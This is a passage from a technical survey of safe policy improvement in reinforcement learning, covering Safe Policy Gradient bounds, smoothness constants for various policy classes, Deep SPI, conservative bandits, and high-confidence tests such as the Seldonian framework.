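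### The safe step with an exact gradient

If the learner knew the exact gradient, the guaranteed gain from a step of size α would be

α‖∇J‖² − (L/2) α²‖∇J‖²

The guaranteed gain is largest at α = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇J‖²/(2L). This is never negative, so performance never falls, and the guarantee has no failure probability. Steps up to 2/L are also safe, but at 2/L the guaranteed gain is zero.

Suppose the cart drives fast half the time. The gradient is −0.58. With L = 100, one update lowers the share of fast driving from 50% to 49.85%, and the guaranteed gain is 0.0017. Lowering the share to 5% takes about 800 updates, or about 8,000 with the first formula's L of 1,000. With the true curvature, two updates would lower it to 3%.

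### Estimated gradients

In practice, the learner estimates the gradient from a batch of N trajectories. Papini and colleagues consider two standard estimators. REINFORCE multiplies the total reward of each trajectory by the sum of its scores. GPOMDP multiplies each reward only by the sum of the scores of the actions up to that point, since later actions cannot affect it, which usually makes the estimate less noisy.

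Let ĝ be the estimate. For both estimators, and for the policies in the table further below, the error is at most ε(δ)/√N with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε(δ) is a known function. If e is this largest error, the true slope along ĝ is at least ‖ĝ‖ − e, and the guaranteed gain becomes

α‖ĝ‖(‖ĝ‖ − e) − (L/2) α²‖ĝ‖²

For a fixed batch, the best step is (1/L)(1 − e/‖ĝ‖). It approaches 1/L as the data increase.

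A bigger batch always guarantees a bigger gain, so some other consideration has to limit its size. Papini and colleagues maximise the guaranteed gain per trajectory. Let u = e/‖ĝ‖ be the relative error. The gain is proportional to (1−u)² and the number of trajectories to 1/u², so the gain per trajectory is proportional to u²(1−u)². This is largest at u = ½, which gives

step size = 1/(2L)

batch size = 4ε(δ)²/‖ĝ‖²

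guaranteed gain = ‖ĝ‖²/(8L)

The learner should thus collect data until the error is at most half the estimated gradient, and then take half the step that would be best with an exact gradient. This requires much more data near a local maximum, where the gradient is small. When the gradient halves, the batch has to be four times as large and the guaranteed gain is a quarter of what it was, so the guaranteed gain per trajectory falls to one sixteenth.

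### Safe Policy Gradient

The formula for the batch size is circular, because it depends on a gradient estimate that the learner has only after collecting the batch. The Safe Policy Gradient algorithm therefore decides as it goes:

1. Run the current policy for one more trajectory and add it to the batch.
2. Recalculate the estimated gradient and the limit on its error.
3. If the error limit is more than half the length of the estimated gradient, go back to step 1.
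4. Otherwise, update the parameters with step size 1/(2L), discard the batch, and start again with the new policy.

Checking after every trajectory gives the algorithm many chances to stop when the estimate is large by chance. To prevent this, the algorithm gives check i only δ/(i(i+1)) of the update's failure probability. It divides the failure probability across updates in the same way, which keeps the total below δ over any number of updates.

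Papini and colleagues prove that the expected batch size is finite whenever the true gradient is not zero. Exactly at a local optimum, where the gradient is zero, the algorithm would most likely never stop collecting data, because it could stop only if the error exceeded its limit, which happens with probability at most δ. The algorithm therefore rarely treats noise as a real gradient, but it needs larger and larger batches as it approaches an optimum.

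The algorithm can run faster and keep its guarantee by using the sharper L and by checking after every hundred trajectories instead of every one. It can also double the step to 1/L, but with the same batch size the guaranteed gain is then exactly zero, so performance is still guaranteed not to fall but no longer guaranteed to improve. For policies with a bounded score, which excludes Gaussian policies, an empirical Bernstein bound allows smaller batches because it uses the measured variation between trajectories instead of assuming the worst case, as the standard bound does.

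The last change is to accept a weaker requirement, such as the milestone constraint. If an update may lower performance by up to D, then with a step of 1/L the error only has to be below ‖ĝ‖/2 + LD/‖ĝ‖. The second term grows as the gradient shrinks, and the sum is never less than √(2LD). The required batch size therefore never exceeds ε(δ)²/(2LD), however small the gradient becomes, except that this limit grows slowly as δ is divided among more checks. The learner also has to estimate D, because its exact performance is unknown, and this estimate uses up some of the allowed failure probability.

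### What the constants come to

The table gives the constants for two common policy classes. Both are linear, meaning their parameters are weights on fixed features of the situation, and M is the maximum length of the feature vector. The Gaussian policy has a fixed standard deviation σ. The softmax policy chooses among a finite number of actions and has a fixed temperature τ. Higher temperatures make it more random.

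| Constant | Gaussian | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| ξ₁ | 2M / (√(2π) σ) | 2M/τ |
| ξ₂ | M²/σ² | 4M²/τ² |
| ξ₃ | M²/σ² | 2M²/τ² |
| L, first formula | 2M²R / (σ²(1−γ)²) · (1 + 2γ/(π(1−γ))) | 2M²R / (τ²(1−γ)²) · (3 + 4γ/(1−γ)) |
| L, sharper formula | 2M²R / (σ²(1−γ)²) | 6M²R / (τ²(1−γ)²) |

In both classes, halving the randomness (σ or τ) makes L four times as large and cuts the safe step to a quarter. The formulas cover the worst case in each class, so a calculation for one particular policy can give a smaller value. For the cart's softmax policy, with M = 1, the sharper formula in the table gives 1,200, while the policy's own values of ξ₂ and ξ₃ gave 100.

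Papini and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small control problem, for which they set R, M and σ to 1, γ to 0.9 and the length of a trajectory to 10 steps. The first formula gives L ≈ 1,350 and the sharper one gives 200. The error function for GPOMDP with a Gaussian policy is

ε(δ) = 4MR/σ · [1 − γᵀ − T(γᵀ − γᵀ⁺¹)]/(1−γ)² · √(14 d log(6/δ))

where T is the length of a trajectory and d the number of parameters. With one parameter and δ = 0.05, ε(δ) is about 991. If the estimated gradient has length 1, the batch size is therefore 4 × 991², or about 3.9 million trajectories for one update. REINFORCE would need 18.2 million.

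Even these figures assume that the learner knows the batch size in advance. If it checks after every trajectory instead, each check gets a smaller share of δ, which raises the GPOMDP figure to about 32 million trajectories. Checking after every hundred trajectories lowers it to about 24 million. On a machine that takes one step per second, 3.9 million trajectories would take 455 days, and 32 million would take ten years. The resulting update guarantees an improvement of 0.0006 on a task where the absolute value of performance is at most 6.5.

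These figures come from worst-case bounds on the error. The actual error is probably far smaller, but a learner that relies on this loses the guarantee.

### The two experiments

The control problem is a one-dimensional linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard test in which a controller must keep a number close to zero using small actions. The state and action both lie between −1 and 1, the next state is their sum, and the penalty is the sum of their squares. The policy draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean is θ times the state, and θ starts at zero. The total failure probability was 5%, and each method ran five times.

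The experiment compared Safe Policy Gradient with AdaBatch, a 2017 method by Papini and colleagues that also adapts its batch size. This problem has a formula for expected performance, so the experiment could calculate it directly instead of estimating it from noisy trials. Every method improved monotonically. Safe Policy Gradient converged faster than AdaBatch, mainly because its steps were more than 100 times as long in most updates. Its batches were smaller than AdaBatch's at the start and mostly larger later. The version with the doubled step reached a good policy sooner, but the original version did better in the long run.

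The constants in this experiment are not quite strict enough for a formal guarantee, because the task's definition allows the cost to reach 2, not 1. Setting R to 2 would double L and make the batches four times as large. Clipping is also essential here because states and costs in an ordinary LQR can grow without limit, and Yuan and colleagues note that its performance is not smooth.

The second experiment used cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The agent pushes the cart left or right and earns 1 for each step until the pole falls, up to 100 steps. Its policy was softmax with a temperature of 1. This time Papini and colleagues used all the faster variants, including the doubled step, and required only the milestone constraint, with a failure probability of 20%. They compared three levels of strictness with plain GPOMDP, which used the same step size but a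 fixed batch of 100 trajectories and had no guarantee.

Looser constraints led to faster learning, and performance stayed above the required threshold. The batch size seemed to settle at a constant value, which is consistent with the limit on batch size under a milestone constraint. It is hard to tell how strict the constraints were, because the paper describes λ = 0.1 as a threshold of 90% of the best performance so far, but its formula gives 10%.

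The most informative result is that the performance of the method without a guarantee did not oscillate noticeably either. Papini and colleagues conclude from this that their settings were still too cautious. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the larger batches prevented any drops in performance. The small step seems to have been enough, much as a fixed mixing weight was enough in the experiments with conservative policy iteration. Here, though, the step size came from a formula rather than trial and error.

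### Earlier and later bounds

Pirotta and colleagues derived a similar guarantee in 2013, but one can calculate its penalty only for Gaussian policies that are linear in their features. Unlike the newer bound, it also depends on the size of the action range. A normal distribution has no limits, so strictly speaking this size is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. It also measures the gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its components, whereas the newer bound uses its ordinary length. With 100 parameters, this can make the penalty up to 100 times as large.

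With a single parameter and a small action range, however, the older bound is competitive. For the LQR problem, with actions between −1 and 1, the penalty is about 530 α²‖∇J‖² in the 2013 bound and 673 α²‖∇J‖² with the first formula for L. Only the sharper formula gives a clearly smaller penalty, 100 α²‖∇J‖². Papini and colleagues say that their penalty is not always smaller.

Papini and colleagues also found a gap in the older proof. The 2013 result for estimated gradients uses the estimate to calculate the guaranteed gain, but the update it describes follows the exact gradient, which no learner has. They say theirs is the first rigorous guarantee for updates that follow the estimate, and they think the extra rigour justifies their algorithm's larger batches.

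More recent work has improved other parts of the method more than the constants. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) still uses an L proportional to 1/(1−γ)². The paper studies how many trajectories a method needs before the gradient's expected length is at most a small ε. For ordinary policy gradient methods, this number grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as much data. In the paper's bound, it also grows as 1/(1−γ)⁶, so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a million.

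The DEF-PG method needs a number of trajectories proportional to 1/ε³, so halving ε takes only 8 times as much data. It occasionally estimates the full gradient from a large batch, and in between it uses small batches to estimate how much the gradient has changed since the last update. These small batches mix trajectories from the current and previous policies, so that neither policy is much more likely than the mixture to produce any given trajectory. Without this mixing, the variance of the estimates can be infinite. With Gaussian policies, this happens as soon as one policy's standard deviation is √2 times that of the policy that collected the data.

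DEF-PG does not replace Safe Policy Gradient, because it guarantees a nearly flat slope on average at the end but allows performance to fall along the way. Its proof also requires a limit on the score of every action. Softmax policies meet this requirement if their features are bounded, but Gaussian policies generally do not. We don't yet know whether a monotonic method could make the same saving. Papini and colleagues listed this combination as future work in 2022.

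Using a constant that fits the current policy, instead of one that must hold for all θ, can also speed up learning. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Model-free Policy Gradient Methods for LQR with Stochastic Data* (2025) does this for LQR problems. An earlier method calculated one safe step size from the initial cost and kept it throughout, while the newer one recalculates the step from the current cost at every update. As the cost falls, the safe step grows, so it is never shorter than the fixed one, and the cost still never rises. This relies on the known structure of LQR problems, whereas the general L requires only a limit on the reward.

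The smoothness requirement can also be weaker. Zhang, Erdogdu and Garg (2022), in *Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods in Weakly Smooth Settings*, allow the score to change in proportion to the distance raised to a power below 1, so it can change very steeply over short distances. The penalty then shrinks more slowly than the square of the step, but still faster than the gain, so short steps remain useful. The weaker requirement admits policies that try distant actions more often than a Gaussian policy does. In a test that rewarded only actions close to an unknown target far from the starting point, such a policy found the reward much sooner. But Zhang and colleagues prove convergence, not improvement at every update. They also assume that the distribution of states settles down at a minimum rate under every policy in the class, a condition on the environment that Papini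 and colleagues do not need.

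## Which policies are left out, and what does that cost?

The smoothing conditions limit how sharply a policy's action probabilities can change with its parameters, in every state and for every parameter value. Some common kinds of policy violate these limits. Others satisfy them but learn more slowly as their actions become less random.

### Deterministic and nearly deterministic policies

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. When its parameters change, the probability of the old action can drop from one to zero at once, so the policy has no score function and cannot belong to a smoothing class. This rules out the best policies in many problems, because every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic optimal policy. Randomness helps mainly when the agent lacks information, as in Wagner's left-or-right example. According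 to *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, random policies also typically fall short of the standards for reliability, safety and traceability in autonomous driving, industrial plants and robotics.

A Gaussian policy with a small standard deviation σ is almost deterministic, but its smoothness constant L is proportional to 1/σ². Suppose the reward at each step is minus the square of the action, and actions do not affect the state. This ignores the clipping that would keep the rewards bounded. The average squared action is the squared mean plus σ², so the noise lowers the expected reward by σ² per step, or σ²/(1−γ) in total. The table uses γ = 0.9 and sets M and R to 1.

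| σ | Performance lost to noise | L | Safe step, 1/(2L) | Relative batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 20,000 | 0.000025 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 2,000,000 | 0.00000025 | 10,000 |

The batch grows as σ shrinks because the error limit ε(δ) is proportional to 1/σ, while the gradient in this example does not depend on σ. Cutting σ to a tenth makes each update need a hundred times as many trajectories and reduces its guaranteed gain to a hundredth, so the guaranteed gain per trajectory falls to one ten-thousandth.

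Changing σ cannot reduce both L and the performance lost to noise, because their product is always 2M²R/(1−γ)³, which is 2,000 here. The loss is larger when the noise also disturbs the state. In the LQR problem, later actions have to correct each random push, so without clipping or a time limit the loss is about 2.4 times as large, even under the best linear policy.

Many practical methods learn σ together with the mean. If σ can approach zero, L has no upper limit and the class is not smoothing. Setting a minimum for σ solves this, but a single L for the whole class must be large enough to hold at that minimum. With a minimum of 0.1, the safe step is about a hundredth of what σ = 1 would allow, even while σ is still 1. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* keeps the noise fixed because all known guarantees on how much data ordinary policy gradient methods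 need fail when its size is learned.

### Softmax policies

A softmax policy can come arbitrarily close to determinism while L stays the same, but its gradient vanishes as it does. If the warehouse cart drives fast with probability p = 1/(1+e^−θ), the gradient contains the factor p(1−p), which approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The required batch size is inversely proportional to the squared gradient, so it grows as the policy nears determinism.

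| Probability of driving fast | Performance | Size of the gradient | Relative batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.571 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 5% | 9.829 | 0.16 | 13 |
| 1% | 9.965 | 0.034 | 290 |
| 0.1% | 9.997 | 0.0035 | 28,000 |

The updates also get shorter. Even with exact gradients and L = 100, going from 1% to 0.1% takes about 26,000 updates, compared with about 800 from 50% to 5%.

In the table, learning slows when there is little left to gain, but the gradient also vanishes when the policy has almost settled on the wrong action. A cart that drives fast 99.9% of the time could gain 2.41 by switching, yet its first update needs a batch about 120,000 times as large as it would if the cart drove fast half the time. A safe learner with a softmax policy should therefore start from a fairly random policy, which may perform badly.

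With the empirical Bernstein bound, the batch size should grow roughly as 1/p instead of 1/p², because the score also varies less as the policy becomes less random. The batch size still has no upper limit.

### Neural networks

The constants that Papini and colleagues calculate are for policies that are linear in fixed features. For neural networks they give only a preliminary analysis, which uses a Gaussian policy with a mean μ(s) that comes from a network. Its score is

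ψ = (a − μ(s))/σ² · ∇μ(s)

and its derivative also contains the network's second derivatives. Let G be the largest possible length of ∇μ and H the largest size of ∇²μ, over all states and weights. The average distance between the action and the mean is about 0.8σ, so the sharper formula for L becomes

L = R/(1−γ)² · ( 2G²/σ² + 0.8H/σ )

The policy is smoothing if G and H are finite. Papini and colleagues say that this may suggest activation functions that are smooth and have bounded derivatives, such as tanh. (An activation function is the nonlinear function that each unit of a network applies to its input.)

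Smooth activations are not enough, though. Take the smallest two-layer network, with one input s between −1 and 1, one tanh unit and two weights:

μ(s) = v · tanh(w s)

The derivative of the mean action with respect to v is tanh(ws), which never exceeds 1. Its derivative with respect to w is v s (1 − tanh²(ws)), which grows in proportion to v. If v is 1,000 and w is close to zero, changing w by 0.001 moves the mean action by about s. Because this sensitivity keeps growing with v, no finite L can hold for all weights.

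The weights therefore need limits too. With σ = 1, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives an L of about 300 if v is capped at 1, about 20,600 if it is capped at 10, and about 2 million if it is capped at 100. L can be even larger in deeper networks, because the gradient for the first layer contains a product of the weights of all later layers. If ten later layers can each double a signal, the gradient can be 1,024 times as long, and L about a million times as large.

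Limiting the weights excludes any policy that needs larger ones. The improvement bound applies only if the new parameters lie within the limits, so the learner has to shorten any step that would cross them. A shorter step in the same direction is still safe, but learning can get stuck at the edge of the allowed range.

ReLU, a very common activation function, causes a different problem. It outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose the mean action is max(0, ws), where w is the weight and the state s is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the reward is minus the action. The mean action is |w| in one state and 0 in the other, so the average reward is −|w|/2, which has a sharp peak at w = 0. The slope stays equally steep near the peak, so an update with a fixed step size eventually jumps across it and lands lower on the other side. Noise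 in the actions does not help, because the kink is in the relation between the weight and the mean.

In a larger problem, the kinks for different states may lie at different weights and average out. How much they average out depends on which states the policy visits, so a bound that relied on this averaging would require information about the environment beyond the size of the reward.

The guarantee does cover a network in which only the last layer learns, because the earlier layers supply fixed features. With 64 tanh units in the last hidden layer, the feature vector has a length of at most 8, so M = 8 and L is 64 times as large as with M = 1. But much of what makes neural networks useful is that they learn good features, and here those features have to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator or an earlier task.

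### Assuming more about the environment, or less about the policy

Randomness in the policy makes up for abrupt changes in the environment, so a learner can do without it if the environment is known to be smooth. In 2015, Pirotta and colleagues assumed known limits on how quickly rewards and transitions change, and derived improvement bounds that also apply to deterministic policies.

Such assumptions differ in how much they exclude. Pirotta and colleagues measured changes in the transitions with the Kantorovich distance, which reflects how far probability has to move. A cart that travels exactly as far as commanded satisfies their condition, because lengthening the command by 1 cm moves the next position by 1 cm. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* instead limits how quickly the logarithm of each transition probability changes. The same cart violates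 that condition, because after any change of command it can no longer land exactly where it did before. The advantage of the stricter condition is that it extends to a limit on curvature, unlike the Kantorovich condition.

Deterministic policies also have their own gradient formula, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, states as

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇μ(s) · ∇ₐQ(s, a) ], at a = μ(s)

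It moves each action in the direction that increases its value Q. This makes learning efficient in many robotics tasks, but it requires an accurate estimate of how Q changes around the chosen action. A deterministic policy never tries the neighbouring actions, so these methods usually add external noise. The formula fails altogether at an edge like the loading dock's.

Zhang and colleagues instead relax the conditions on the policy. Their weaker conditions allow policies in which the probability of an action at distance x from the centre is proportional to exp(−|x|^κ), with κ between 1 and 2. A Gaussian policy has κ = 2. If the only rewarding actions lie within 1 of a target that is 3.9 away, the Gaussian policy finds one about once in 49,000 tries, and a policy with κ = 1.5 about once in 680. Such a policy narrowly fails the original definition because its score has no derivative at the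 centre, although the averages in the smoothing conditions are finite. The weaker conditions still exclude deterministic policies.

### Learning with noise and deploying without it

People often train a Gaussian policy and then deploy only its mean. In the example with the squared action, this removes the entire performance loss caused by the noise, because the best mean is zero with or without noise.

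*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* asks how much can go wrong in general. It proves that switching off the noise changes performance by at most

K σ √d

where d is the number of dimensions of the action and K measures how sensitive performance is to small changes in the actions. K is finite only if the environment is smooth enough, and it can grow as 1/(1−γ)². The mean of the best noisy policy may fall short of the best deterministic policy by up to twice this amount. The paper also gives an example with a shortfall of at least 0.28Kσ√d, so a bound of this form cannot be much tighter.

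This result gives deterministic policies a weaker form of the monotonic improvement guarantee. If an update does not lower the noisy policy's performance, it can lower the deterministic version's by at most 2Kσ√d. A smaller σ tightens this bound but increases L. If learning takes place on the real machine, the machine runs the noisy policy until learning ends.

The paper proves convergence and calculates how much data it requires. With fixed noise, getting within ε of the best noisy policy takes a number of trajectories proportional to 1/ε³. Getting within ε of the best deterministic policy requires noise that shrinks with ε, and the number of trajectories grows as 1/ε⁵ in smooth environments or 1/ε⁷ under weaker assumptions. Halving ε therefore takes 8 times as much data in the fixed-noise case, but 32 or 128 times as much in the deterministic case. These results also assume that every policy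 well below the best has a noticeable gradient. The paper presents them as a demonstration that convergence is possible, not as a recipe for choosing the noise level σ.

The paper also analyses noise in the parameters instead of the actions. The learner draws random parameters around θ at the start of each trial and follows the resulting deterministic policy until the trial ends. Averaging over the parameters smooths performance directly, with a curvature of at most R/((1−γ)σ²) for any form of policy, including a ReLU network. But the amount of data the paper's bounds require grows with the number of parameters. With fixed noise and no smoothness assumptions, it grows with the square of that number, which is a factor of 100 million for a network with 10,000 weights.

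*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) tested action noise and parameter noise on tasks that limit a cost separate from the reward. With action noise, the gap between the noisy policy and its deterministic version widened as the noise level σ grew. With parameter noise, the gap in cost also widened, but the gap in reward did so consistently only when the learned policy performed reasonably well. An intermediate σ gave the best deterministic policy that kept to the cost limit. That value differs between problems, so finding it takes experiments.

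### Deep SPI

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) proposes a guarantee of safe policy improvement (SPI) for policies that use neural networks. Its rule limits the importance weight, which is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio must lie between 2 − C and C for every action in every state, where C is between 1 and 2. The new policy must also keep every action that the old one sometimes takes, and may not add any others.

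This restricts each step, but it also excludes deterministic policies. A cart that always drives fast could never change. If C is 1.1, a cart that drives fast half the time can reduce that share by a tenth at each update, so it takes 22 updates to get to 5%, and it can approach "always slow" but never reach it.

By the first theorem, if each update picks the policy within these limits that has the highest average advantage, performance never falls and converges to that of the best policy overall. Delgrange and colleagues prove this with a general theory called mirror learning. The guarantee that performance never falls also follows from the performance difference identity. The limits apply to each state separately, so the learner can choose the best permissible probabilities in each state without affecting the others. Keeping the old probabilities is always permissible and gives an average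 advantage of zero, so the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state. Performance therefore cannot fall, however large C is.

This argument explains why the theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The states and actions must be finite in number, and the sampling must cover every state.
- The advantages must be exact.
- The policy must be free to change in one state without changing in another. In a neural network all states share the same weights, so an update that helps in one state can do harm in another.

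The other main theorems cover more general states, but they guarantee less. They concern an agent that learns a simplified model of its environment. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each state into a shorter description, and the model predicts rewards and transitions from these descriptions. If the agent improves its policy within the model, then

true gain ≥ gain in the model − ζ

Here ζ (zeta) is an allowance for the model's errors:

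ζ = T · ( e_R/γ + K_V e_P ) · ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1−γ) )

T is the average length of an episode (a trial that ends and restarts). The terms e_R and e_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and transitions on the old policy's data. K_V measures how quickly values change between similar descriptions, and D is the largest importance weight. The theorem requires that C, and therefore D, be below 1/γ and that the model's transitions not magnify small differences too much.

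The allowance can easily be so large that the bound is vacuous, meaning true but weaker than what is known without it. Suppose γ is 0.99, episodes last 1,000 steps, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and D is 1.005. If the model predicts transitions perfectly but is wrong about rewards by 0.001 on average, the allowance ζ is about 302, even though the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200. To certify a gain of 1, the average reward error would have to be below about 0.000003.

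These errors are exact averages, which the agent doesn't know. Another theorem allows the agent to estimate them from samples, but only if the encoder has finitely many possible descriptions.

The last main theorem shows that if the model's errors are small, the encoder is likely to keep giving different descriptions to states with very different values after an update. A small maze shows why this matters. The agent enters an upper corridor 80% of the time and a lower one otherwise. At the end, going right is safe in both, while going up brings a large reward in the upper corridor and a much larger penalty in the lower one. Under a policy that always goes right, the two ends have the same value, so the encoder need not distinguish them. In an experiment that respected the limit on C, PPO merged them and learned to always go right, for a return of about 4.8, while the new algorithm, DeepSPI,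 kept them apart and reached about 8.

The main experiment used 57 Atari video games with added randomness. DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and predicted transitions better than an earlier method that also learned a model, but it took about 62 minutes per run, compared with PPO's 17. Delgrange and colleagues describe these results as preserving the properties of safe policy improvement. However, the runs allowed importance weights of up to 1.1, while the theorems about the model require them to stay below 1.01 when γ = 0.99. The algorithm also doesn't enforce its limit; it only removes the incentive to exceed it. The Atari scores are therefore evidence that learning a model alongside the policy is useful, but they provide little evidence about the guarantee. A variant that improved its policy entirely within the model, the situation the bound covers, had a lower median score than PPO.

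### The cost to exploration

A learner discovers better actions only by trying them, and trying an unfamiliar action may lower performance. Papini and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious approach could prevent exploration and make some tasks very hard to learn.

The problem is easy to see when σ is adjustable. In the example with the squared action, performance changes with σ at a rate of −2σ/(1−γ), so a learner that follows the gradient reduces the noise starting with the first update. This improves performance immediately, but it also raises L and slows all later learning. Increasing σ would speed up learning, but it would first lower performance, which monotonic improvement forbids. In 2020, Papini, Battistello and Restelli proposed choosing σ with a separate objective that also accounts for its effect on learning speed, while still controlling its effect on performance.

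Research on bandits gives a more precise idea of how much is lost. A bandit is a problem with a single state, in which the learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions. In 2016, Wu and colleagues studied a version with one familiar default action, which earns μ on average, and K unfamiliar ones. At every point, the learner's total reward must be at least 1 − α times what the default would have earned by then.

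Each use of the default earns αμ more than the guarantee requires, and the learner can use this surplus to explore. An unfamiliar action may earn nothing, so at α = 10% the learner has to use the default nine times before it can safely try something new. At α = 1% it has to do so 99 times, and at α = 0 it can never try anything that might be worse than the default.

A rough calculation gives the total loss. Suppose each of the K unfamiliar actions is better or worse than the default by a small amount D. The learner needs about 1/D² trials of each action to tell which. If most of the actions are worse, these trials lose about K/D in total. To build up enough allowance under the constraint to cover that loss, the learner must play the default for about K/(αμD) rounds, and in each of them it misses the D that the best action would have added. The total loss is therefore about K/(αμ), regardless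 of D. Wu and colleagues proved that no method satisfying the constraint can avoid a loss of this order in every problem, and dividing α by ten makes that loss ten times as large.

This loss does not grow with time, whereas the reward ordinarily lost while learning in a bandit grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The constraint therefore matters little in a long enough run. In 2020, Garcelon and colleagues extended the approach to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. Their regret bounds (limits on the total reward lost during learning) also show that the constraint does not prevent efficient learning in the long run.

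Monotonic improvement is stricter because it compares each policy with the one before, so past rewards cannot offset the risk of a new trial, however high they were. A learner can explore only through the randomness already in its current policy, so the choice of the initial policy and its noise matters much more.

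## Can a test on held-out data avoid restricting the policies?

All the guarantees so far depend on how a method changes its policy. Another approach is to let any method propose a new policy, then test it on separate data. The learner adopts the new policy only if a statistical bound shows, with high confidence, that it is good enough, and otherwise keeps the old one. The guarantee then depends only on the test, so the new policy could be deterministic, use a ReLU network or differ greatly from the old one. But the test data usually come from the old policy, so they contain little information about policies that behave very differently.

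### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, worked out this strategy for reinforcement learning. The user chooses a performance threshold and a failure probability δ. The method then has five steps:

1. Split the recorded trajectories into a training set (one fifth) and a test set (the rest).
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy. Any learning algorithm would do. Theirs looks for a policy with high predicted performance that also seems likely to pass the test.
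3. Estimate the candidate's performance from the test set. Because these trajectories come from the old policy, multiply the return of each one by its importance weight.
4. Calculate a lower confidence bound, a number that exceeds the candidate's true performance with probability at most δ.
5. If the bound reaches the threshold, return the candidate. If not, return "no solution found" and keep the old policy.

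The importance weight of a trajectory with T steps is

w = π′(a₁|s₁)/π(a₁|s₁) × … × π′(a_T|s_T)/π(a_T|s_T)

where π is the old policy and π′ the candidate. If the candidate is twice as likely as the old policy to produce a trajectory, the return of that trajectory counts twice. The environment responds to an action in the same way under both policies, so its probabilities cancel and the learner doesn't need to know them. The weighted returns average out to the candidate's true performance, as long as the old policy sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take.

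The guarantee holds however step 2 searches for a candidate. A poor search wastes data, but a candidate whose performance is below the threshold still passes the test with probability at most δ. If the threshold is the old policy's performance, requiring a candidate to meet it is the baseline constraint with λ = 1. The experiments used an estimate of that performance as the threshold, and the guarantee does not cover errors in the estimate.

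Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to calculate the bound. A concentration inequality holds for any distribution of weighted returns, but it is conservative. Student's t-test assumes that the average weighted return is normally distributed. The bootstrap resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much that average varies. The t-test and the bootstrap need less data, but their error rates can exceed δ, so Thomas and colleagues call them "semi-safe".

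The experiments set δ to 5% and tested the method on a small grid, an advertising problem and mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. On mountain car with the concentration inequality, the method never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories, but 900 were enough for an improvement. With 5,000 trajectories, it reached an optimal policy under all three bounds. Daedalus, a version that repeats the procedure, found improvements from as few as 50 trajectories with the bootstrap. On the grid, conservative policy iteration would have needed more trajectories for its first update than the whole experiment used.

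Daedalus makes better use of the data because each accepted policy collects the next batch. With 200 trajectories on mountain car and the less strict bounds, it reached a normalised return between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single round. But the version in the experiments reuses test data that have already influenced which policies it chose later, so its guarantee strictly holds only until the first change of policy. The observed error rates were still far below 5%. No bad policy passed on the grid or in the advertising problem, and the error rate on mountain car was below 0.6%.

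### The Seldonian framework

The same structure works for other requirements and other kinds of machine learning. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call it the Seldonian framework, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. An algorithm a, which turns data D into a solution a(D), must satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

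The user chooses g, a measure of undesirable behaviour that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. Setting g to the old policy's performance minus the new one's gives the high-confidence policy improvement guarantee. The probability is over the randomness in the data, so if one ran the algorithm on many separate datasets, at most a fraction δ of the runs would return an unacceptable solution. "No solution found" counts as acceptable, so an algorithm that always gave this answer would satisfy the guarantee but be useless.

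In one of their examples, algorithms predict students' university grades from entrance exams, using data on 43,303 students in Brazil. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05, with a probability of about 95%.

In another example, algorithms adjust insulin doses before meals for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and g measures any increase in low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. Across 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. But it chose from a short list of alternatives supplied in advance, all within the range of treatments the data covered. It also used a t-test, so Thomas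 and colleagues call it "quasi-Seldonian".

### Coverage

Suppose the data come from a warehouse cart that always drives slowly, and the candidate policy always drives fast. The candidate would never take any of the recorded actions, so every importance weight is zero and so is the estimated performance. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, missing actions can only lower the estimate, so the lower bound remains valid, as *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows. The missing data therefore can't cause a bad policy to pass the test, but they also prevent a good one from passing.

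The held-out data need to cover only what the candidate policy would do. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this makes evaluating one policy easier than finding the best one, which requires data on what the best policy would do.

Partial coverage is enough in principle, but it can require enormous amounts of data. Suppose the old cart drives slowly half the time and the candidate does so 75% of the time. Each slow drive then has a ratio of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and a trajectory of 20 slow drives has a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the simplest confidence bounds, subtracts the following margin from the average weighted return:

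margin = b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Here b is the largest possible weighted return and n is the number of trajectories. With returns between 0 and 1, b is 3,325. At δ = 5%, the margin with 10,000 trajectories is about 41, so the bound is vacuous because we already know that the true performance is at least 0.

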